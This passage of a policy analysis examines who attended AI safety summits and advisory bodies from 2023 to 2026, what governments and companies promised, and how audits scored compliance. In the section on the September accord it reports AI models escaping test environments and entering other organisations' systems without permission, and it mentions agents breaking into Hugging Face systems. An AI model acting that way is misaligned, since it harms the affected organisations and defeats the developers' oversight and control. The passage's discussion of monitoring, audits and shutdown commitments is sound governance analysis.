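Governments sent people of very different rank. Sunak, US vice president Kamala Harris and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was a few months old, all attended, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only head of government besides Sunak to come from the G7 group of rich democracies. Joe Biden, Emmanuel Macron and Olaf Scholz stayed away. The list included only three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and one Latin American country (Brazil), and it did not include Russia.

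China's presence was the most disputed. Its government sent a vice minister of science and technology, and Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also had places. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of allied governments and leading AI companies, without China, to discuss testing new models. The published list covers the summit as a whole, so it doesn't show that some guests were missing from this meeting. It also leaves out Sunak's conversation with Musk, who got more of the prime minister's time in public than any other executive. The Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported that the conversation had been arranged for the Thursday evening, after the summit closed.

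### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The leaders' session at the Seoul summit in May 2024 was smaller and more selective. South Korea's president and Sunak led it online for the leaders of a few countries, mostly G7 members, and company figures including Musk and Samsung's chairman, Jay Y. Lee. China did not take part in that session but joined a meeting of ministers the next day. Nine of the 16 companies that signed the main pledge were American. The Chinese signatory was Zhipu, which had not been at Bletchley. Alibaba and Tencent had been at Bletchley but did not sign.

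France tried to widen participation in the Paris summit of February 2025. It set up an international steering committee and organised the preparations around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Each theme had its own envoy and working groups, so outside organisations could contribute for months before the event. France also consulted more than 10,000 citizens and about 200 expert organisations. More than a thousand people attended the summit. Unions and charities had more ways to take part than at Bletchley, and they could start earlier, which may matter more because diplomats have usually drafted most of a summit's text before it opens.

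More of the powerful governments sent senior people to Paris. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing represented China, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the summit with Macron. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not go. Reuters reported that the United States had also dropped plans to bring staff from its AI Safety Institute, who specialize in testing models. American companies still sent their own specialists. A simple count would record the United States as present at both Bletchley and Paris, but its Paris delegation had less technical knowledge independent of the companies.

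The New Delhi summit was larger still. The organisers gave figures of 60 ministers and 500 AI leaders, or about eight AI leaders for each minister, though "AI leaders" was loosely defined and not limited to executives. India, like France, used working groups to prepare the summit. The United States sent Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, which was awkward for any Chinese delegation.

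Not everyone registered for the New Delhi summit had the same access. The organisers kept civil society participants out on the day Modi spoke, when heads of government and chief executives were gathered in one place. An attendance list would still include the excluded participants as present at the summit.

Frontier AI became less prominent in the summits' declarations as the guest lists grew, but wider participation didn't necessarily draw attention away from severe risks. France wanted investment, and India wanted AI to help poorer countries develop, so either host might have moved away from frontier risks even with only 150 guests.

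### Forums and boards in the United States

American officials have relied more on invited forums and advisory boards. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators ran nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. The first, on 13 September, had 22 guests and an audience of more than 60 senators. About half the guests ran or had run technology companies, including Musk, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang. The others included the heads of the AFL-CIO, a teachers' union and a screenwriters' union, as well as civil rights leaders and AI researchers. The British government left unions out of the Bletchley summit seven weeks later.

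Reporters could not attend, and senators mostly had to listen without asking questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren and others objected to meeting the executives behind closed doors. Later forums covered work, elections, copyright, national security and other subjects, with fewer famous chief executives, and brought the total number of participants to more than 150. In May 2024 the four senators published a policy roadmap. Although civil society had held many of the seats at the forums, a coalition of civil society groups responded with a "shadow report" which argued that the roadmap put the industry's interests first.

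The Department of Homeland Security announced its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. The board advised on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport, so an airline and an oil company had seats alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Of its 22 members, 13 were company executives. Five came from civil society groups, including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and one, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, was an academic. The other three were a governor, a mayor and the White House science adviser. Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, said that leaving out social media companies was deliberate, so neither Zuckerberg nor Musk had a seat.

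The board lasted less than a year. In November 2024 it published recommended roles for AI companies, infrastructure operators and governments. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, which ended the board.

The president's main outside advisers on technology are now the members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) introduced the first members in March. FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of biology societies, lists all 13 and their employers. They included Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and the investor Marc Andreessen. The physicist John Martinis was the only university scientist, and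 no member came from a union, charity or campaign group.

The American Institute of Physics calls this a "striking departure" from earlier councils. Biden's council had 28 members, 19 of them academic researchers, according to Scientific American. The magazine also found that every council since 2001 had included at least ten such researchers, apart from those Trump appointed. The White House has said it will add members, up to a maximum of 24. Even if all 11 new members were academics, the council would be half academics, compared with about two-thirds under Biden.

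| Body | Business | Academic and civil society | Government and international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, 2023 (organisations, excluding the British government) | 40 | 46 | 34 |
| Homeland Security board, 2024 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Biden's science council | 9, including government members | 19 | Counted under business |
| Trump's science council, March 2026 | 12 | 1 | 0, excluding the chairs |

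The science council is a general body, so its membership figures are only a rough guide to who takes part in AI policy. Its 12 business members include the heads of a nuclear fission company and a nuclear fusion company, and a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Google and Meta are the only companies represented that build frontier AI. Martinis, the academic, once led Google's work on quantum computers and later co-founded a quantum computing company. One expert told Scientific American that councils have usually reflected the president's priorities, which for this administration are AI, quantum technology and nuclear power. Presidents choose advisers to suit the advice they want, so companies may have had little to do with who was appointed.

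Huang and Su sat on both the 2024 board and the council. Altman and Dario Amodei lost their seats when the board ended, and Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, reports that Musk and Altman were left off the new council. The civil rights and digital rights groups also lost their seats, and no similar group gained one. The change of government thus removed some companies and all of civil society, but the companies, unlike the civil society groups, had other routes to the president afterwards.

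In October 2026, Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", whose members all come from inside government or close to it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Clayton as leader, together with Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

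Companies formally have no seats on the task force. Trump said that it would consult them, along with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. But Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen's investment firm, Michael was a senior executive at Uber, and Sacks is a technology investor. A count by current job classes all three as officials and omits their earlier careers, which are relevant to concerns about cultural capture.

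### What the lists leave out

Attendance is at best a crude measure of access. A list gives Google and a charity with five employees one line each, and it doesn't record who spoke, who saw the draft text beforehand or who turned down an invitation. For example, *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026) bases its count for the September 2026 White House lunch on a list of acceptances obtained by the news site Axios. The public first learned the names through that leak, and the list recorded who planned to come rather than who attended.

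The number of seats companies hold can also be a poor measure of their influence, because it leaves out contacts that membership lists don't record. Amodei was not on the science council but had dinner with the president. The task force has no company members, yet its chairs reportedly agreed on the December safety deadlines with company leaders.

The largest gap in these records is private talks, which may leave no list at all. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration and the companies had been discussing the matter privately since the summer.

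In VandeHei's account, Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption in use, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work and asked the companies to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. The talks also led the NSA to warn the public sooner than the companies had expected. It urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

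The companies gave their own version in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography and promptly told the government. The companies then consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The statement didn't mention a request to pause or announce a pause. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which reads like a reply to such a request. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

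These accounts conflict over the pause, but the companies confirm the private consultation, which dealt with a more serious matter than most summit sessions do. Nobody has published a list of participants. A researcher relying on guest lists for the second half of 2026 would find the September lunch and the task force, but no sign that the NSA and the companies were deciding together how much to tell the public about a weakness in its encryption.

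If VandeHei is right, the government also put pressure on the companies in this case, with officials trying to slow them down as they have done before. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, "like a secret regulatory regime". That would give the government real power over the industry, but outsiders would find it very hard to judge whether officials were using it well, or whether a company had talked them out of using it.

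## What executives and governments have promised at their meetings

Public meetings usually end with a document, while private talks may leave no record. These documents are better evidence of what the participants agreed than guest lists are, because anyone can read the exact words. It is harder to tell from them who got their way, because governments and companies rarely publish drafts or rejected wording.

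The value of a promise depends on who made it, what they promised to do and by when, who checks, and what happens if they don't do it. This table has no column for the last point because none of these texts sets a penalty.

| Text | Who signed | Main promise | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Test models for dangers before release | None | The companies, with outside testers of their choice |
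| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Identify shared risks and develop national policies | None | Nobody |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, more later | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that are too risky | February 2025, for the framework | The companies |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or the UK | Make AI more widely available and less harmful to the environment | None | Nobody |
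| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | Spread the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation | None | Nobody |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies and President Trump | Set up internal controls, an outside assessment and a board committee | None at signing; dates added in December | An auditor hired by the company, and its own board |
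| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | Disclose known risks, be able to shut models down, share incident reports | None | National authorities, and outside evaluators "where appropriate" |

Promises were most specific in the texts that companies signed and vaguest in those that only governments signed. This is partly because a declaration for dozens of governments can include only what all of them will accept.

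### The company promises of 2023 and 2024

The seven companies that came to the White House in July 2023 made eight promises. They said they would test new models for dangers, using their own staff and outside experts, share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They would also encourage outsiders to report flaws, help people recognise AI-made sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on much the same issues took effect.

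Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. An outsider can find out whether a company has a channel for reporting flaws, but it is hard to say what would count as failing to "prioritize research" on risks to society.

Ten months later, all seven companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. One paragraph of the document repeats the White House list almost item by item, as "current best practices". A list that American companies had agreed on with the US government thus became the starting point for firms from South Korea, France, China and the United Arab Emirates.

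The new part was the safety framework. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their development and use, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It also agreed to explain how it would keep risks below these thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or release the model. This is the companies' strongest promise in the seven texts, because keeping it could mean giving up a valuable product.

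But the company also makes every judgement that the promise depends on. A company might set its threshold at a model that could guide a complete beginner through making a biological weapon. If it then builds a model that could greatly help a trained biologist but could not get a beginner through the process, it can release that model without breaking its promise, even if an outside expert thinks the threshold is far too high. The signatories did agree to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples, and seek input from their home governments "as appropriate".

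The companies also kept the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they give their reasons in public. This is reasonable in a young field, since a company should be able to drop a test that turns out to be useless. But a company could also use this right to raise a threshold just as one of its models approaches it. Each company needs only to explain how outsiders take part in checks, "if at all", so a company that involves nobody can keep this promise by saying so.

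The Seoul text was unusual in having a deadline. The companies had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France, so outsiders could check compliance from that date, as later audits have done. The British government added the last new signatories to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The approaching meeting may have encouraged latecomers to sign.

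### What governments signed at the summits

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said the developers of such models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and agreed to identify shared risks, develop their own policies and meet again. No company signed the declaration, and no government took on an enforceable duty. The main achievement was that the United States and China signed the same warning. At a smaller meeting on the second day, governments and companies agreed in a separate statement that governments should have a part in testing new models before and after release. This promise was more practical than any in the declaration, but it wasn't legally binding either.

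The Paris statement of February 2025 had different aims. About 60 countries, including China and India, said they wanted AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable. They also wanted to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI, prevent a few firms from dominating the market, and limit AI's energy use. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, which in diplomatic language is weaker than welcoming or endorsing them.

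The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's statement, but for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. Counting refusals would therefore group together governments with different objections.

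Both governments accepted the New Delhi Declaration a year later. It had far more supporters than the Bletchley Declaration but committed them to less, since its projects were voluntary and it did not mention frontier AI. Separately, companies in New Delhi promised to share anonymised information about how people use AI, which could help governments plan for changes in work, and to improve testing in more languages. Both promises are useful, but they have little to do with the severe risks that most of the same companies had addressed in Seoul.

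### From the June order to the September accord

The American documents of 2026 show more fully how meetings lead to a written text. The first was Trump's June executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Executive orders bind government agencies but not private firms, so it could only ask companies for early access to powerful models.

Officials spent about two months on the details, and in August they went through the resulting scheme for voluntary model tests with more than ten firms. The scheme is unpublished, so outsiders can't compare its wording with that of the other texts, but it is the only part of the American sequence in which the government does the checking. The value of that check depends partly on how independent the government's testing centre is. The Associated Press reported concerns about the centre's independence in November, in a story that PBS News carried.

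Meanwhile the companies were disclosing accidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day. According to Kinnard, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta instead played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

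These disagreements were still unresolved when the executives came to the White House for lunch on 29 September. Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos also attended. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came instead of Altman, who spoke at the company's developer conference that day. Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson attended for the government.

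Trump, Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg signed the resulting document. Musk signed for xAI, which some later documents list under its parent company, SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both had signed the 2023 White House promises and the Seoul text.

The document is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and the administration also calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

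The terms take up one page. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the wording. Each company is to have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, both in training and in use. They cover cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems by themselves.
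2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

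On who checks, this goes further than the Seoul text, because every signatory must hire an outsider. On what a company must do, it is weaker. The accord has no thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model. (Five of the six companies had already made that promise in Seoul, and nothing in the accord cancels it.)

The outside auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether the model is safe. Suppose a company sets an alarm to go off when a model breaks into more than ten outside computers in a test. An auditor could confirm that the alarm works, but would not assess whether the limit should have been one computer unless the company agreed to include that question.

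The signatories open the accord by holding every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is closer to what Huang and Zuckerberg had been arguing than to Amodei's call for a joint slowdown. This doesn't prove that the two men persuaded anyone, because Trump had promised earlier the same day never to stifle the technology, and a text about self-policing suited that position regardless of what the executives said at lunch.

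Kinnard reports that Trump also described a promise by companies to pay more towards local schools or reduce energy costs in places where residents oppose new data centres. This promise is not among the four layers. An oral promise like this is even harder to check than a written one, because people may later disagree about what was promised.

Two months later, on 3 December, the White House published deadlines after its AI task force had met the six companies. Stan lists them all. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditor's work has no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time and wait years for a report without missing any of these dates.

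### A start, or a substitute for law

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. When asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with it. Duball points out that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. The omission matters because the commission can act against firms that deceive their customers, which might include a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one. Breaking such a promise may therefore have legal consequences, but only if the commission chooses to bring a case.

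The signatories mainly defend the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters, "This isn't the only thing we will ever do", and Amodei also called it "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories accepted in writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, and they committed to the steps whether or not a law required them.

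This defence has some support. The December deadlines show that the signatories kept working on the text, and a company can hire an auditor much faster than Congress can pass a law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that still leaves questions unanswered. But the promises of 2023 were also supposed to last only until regulation arrived, and three years later Congress was at an impasse. Johnson told reporters after the lunch that the proposals in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete", and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. Nobody has said when the next step after the accord is due.

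Critics object most to the absence of consequences. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that internal controls and outside auditors had already appeared in draft state and federal rules. The companies may have agreed to do early what they expected to be required to do later. They may also have hoped that a voluntary version would make a compulsory one seem unnecessary. The agreement's text is consistent with both explanations. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight goes.

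Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants "robust legal liability", along with regulation and an end to the race between companies. Liability means a company pays for the harm it causes. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion accident from 2% to 1%. On average it prevents $20 million of harm (1% of $2 billion), so the public is better off with it. Without liability, the company saves $10 million by leaving the safeguard out. Liability gives the company a financial reason to install it, without any official needing to understand how it works.

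This argument is strong for moderate accidents but weaker for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns and courts act only after the harm. Victims must also prove what caused their loss, which could be difficult when an AI agent acted by itself. American courts may soon have to deal with some of these problems. Plaintiffs in a class action accuse OpenAI of violating California law when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs reject the agents' autonomy as a defence. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

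Another criticism is that the accord requires an independent auditor without defining one. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it assesses, or might agree to leave out the main risks. Customers could then mistake a narrow report for approval of the whole system. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods, and a review of the auditors' work.

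Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments and would probably gain customers from formal requirements. But the gap in the text is real, and other auditing professions have needed rules about it. Those rules would cost money, and Desai warns that smaller developers must be able to afford an assessment. The two criticisms support each other. An auditor's report could help a court decide whether a company had been careless, and a company that might have to pay damages has more reason to hire an auditor who finds problems.

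### When competitors make promises together

Companies that agree on safety measures with their competitors may break the law. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. An agreement to develop AI more slowly might fall under this rule even if the companies sincerely want to prevent an accident. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by saying that competition itself is unsafe.

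Amodei anticipated the problem in the September essay. It suggested that the government mediate safety talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials would not need to take part in talks held under a waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements, but he thought companies could start work under existing law without waiting for an exemption.

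Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) and Google in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when the other leaders publicly supported Amodei's proposal. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

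The plaintiffs will first have to prove an agreement. Several executives praising the same essay on the same day is not obviously an agreement to act, and courts have usually required more than similar behaviour by competitors. The plaintiffs would also have to show that development slowed, or would slow, and that subscribers lost something as a result. The case was apparently still pending in early December 2026, with no reported ruling or settlement.

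The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This follows a long-standing distinction in American law, which generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would limit competition, but they can violate antitrust law if they adopt the same rule by private agreement. Antitrust law therefore gives AI companies a reason, besides gaining favours, to work through governments.

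A meeting with officials doesn't by itself make an agreement legal. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly approved. The September accord mostly avoids this problem because each company promises to control its own models and none promises to slow down. The main joint activity is regular meetings on standards. Courts are usually more tolerant of standards because they weigh the benefits of standards against the harm to competition. The government announced no waiver with the accord. Legal caution may be one reason the lunch, which followed calls for a joint slowdown, ended with a list of separate duties.

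### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November heads of government and chief executives signed a joint text in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, along with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The Next Web reported on a "Paris Call for AI Safety and Security" of the same date, with six countries and ten companies. This is almost certainly the same document, but it is unclear why the counts differ.

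The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI. That leaves Anthropic and OpenAI as the only companies that signed both this declaration and the White House accord.

The developers promised to have ways of shutting down the models under their control, including during training and internal use. This is more concrete than anything in the White House accord about what happens when a model misbehaves, and its only qualification is that the company must control the model. The promise on outside testing is more heavily qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep this promise without changing what it already does.

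Another passage commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This adds little where no such standards exist, but it would cover any that governments adopt later. The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a common format and to share information about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage. Pascal and other critics had asked for something similar in Washington, though the Paris signatories also wanted legal certainty for the companies.

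Another text followed within a month. King Charles III had invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and two months of negotiation produced ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs conferences, drafted them. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026) that the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had signed three sets of promises in just over two months, with different wording and partners. Signing many texts may show commitment, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know which promise to hold a company to.

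### How the subject changed

The focus of the summit texts shifted from severe risk to investment and development, and host governments made most of the visible choices behind that shift. Britain limited the first summit to frontier AI. In Seoul, the hosts gave innovation and inclusion equal standing with safety in the leaders' declaration, while the companies' own text still focused on severe risks. France renamed its event the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. India chose the name AI Impact Summit and gave priority to access for poorer countries.

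Many companies probably liked this change, since talk of investment is good for business. But there is little sign that they demanded it, and at least one objected. Amodei's company was more interested in severe risk than the government hosting the 2025 Paris summit, which he called a missed opportunity because it had paid too little attention to the risks of a fast-moving technology.

Severe risk returned to the agenda in the autumn of 2026. France hosted both Paris meetings, but only the second meeting's text mentions loss of control and models that don't follow their developers' intentions. The American government, which had refused to sign in Paris in 2025, now asked companies to monitor their models for some of the same dangers. That summer's accidents and the executives' own warnings are more likely causes of this reversal than the preferences of particular hosts, because France and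 the United States had the same leaders as in 2025.

Those warnings are probably the clearest case of company influence in this sequence. Amodei, Altman and Musk helped put loss of control over AI on the president's agenda within weeks, but did not get the slower pace they had asked for.

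## Audits of whether companies and governments kept their promises

Outside researchers have compared several of these promises with what the signatories did afterwards. Nearly all of this work covers companies, and most of it relies on documents that the companies chose to publish.

### The White House promises of 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the eight promises by July 2024. Most of the promises were too vague to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers turned 30 phrases from the text into yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators. The promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it.

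The researchers read model documentation, policies and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to find more. They counted only what each company had published itself by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76%. The whole team settled the rest. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

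The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%.

| Promise | Indicators | OpenAI | Apple | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 3 | 3 | 0 | 35% |
| Share information on risks | 4 | 4 | 1 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 2 | 0 | 23% |
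| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 | 0 | 34% |
| Label AI-made sound and images | 4 | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 5 | 1 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 3 | 2 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 0 | 35% |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 4 | 53% |

OpenAI scored 25 out of 30, or 83%. It lost one point on model weights because the researchers found no evidence of an insider threat programme, and two on public reporting because it had not fully described the limitations of its o1 model or said which uses were appropriate. It lost a fourth for not mentioning a trust and safety team, and a fifth for not helping citizens to understand AI, a point that no company earned.

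Apple earned its four points for joining a government-run consortium, describing what its models can do, and doing research on safety and privacy. It had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while every other company had at least 15. Apple got no point for reporting safety evaluations, although it had published some results on harmful output. IBM and Nvidia missed the same point because their published tests did not cover chemical, biological or nuclear dangers, so a zero can mean that a company published something but not enough.

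Public reporting has seven indicators, so it counts more than three times as much toward the score as rewards for reporting flaws. If all eight promises count equally, the average falls only to 49%, and OpenAI and Apple keep their ranks.

The scores for single promises are less reliable. Companies whose main models don't produce sound or images got full marks for labelling them, which raised the average for that promise from 84% among the eight companies whose models do to 92% overall. The paper's summary gives an average of 17% for protecting model weights, with 11 companies at zero, but its detailed results give 23%. The second figure is higher because the detailed tables give full marks to Palantir, a data analysis company that the researchers didn't think developed frontier models. With either figure, protecting weights has the lowest average of any promise.

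This low score is hard to interpret, because a company that describes its security in detail may help thieves. But at least one AI developer had published enough to earn each of the three points, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

Every company described its models' abilities, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had a standing arrangement to share non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Officials invite companies into policymaking largely for what the companies know, so the other companies' failure to show such an arrangement may be the most important gap in the results.

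The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. Companies received points for membership on two indicators, but these account for at most seven percentage points. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better.

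### Which companies published a safety framework

The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because companies agreed to produce a particular document by a particular date. Sixteen companies made the promise in May 2024 and four more joined later. Three of the original signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and tracks the frameworks.

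In March 2025, the month after the Paris deadline, METR (2025) counted 12 published frameworks. Nine of them came from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, though xAI's was still a draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published that December, ten months after the deadline, lists the same 12.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, Inflection AI from the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. It lists IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as having failed,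 which matches METR's six plus IBM and Samsung. The share that kept the promise was 60% if IBM and Samsung count as failures and 70% if they do not.

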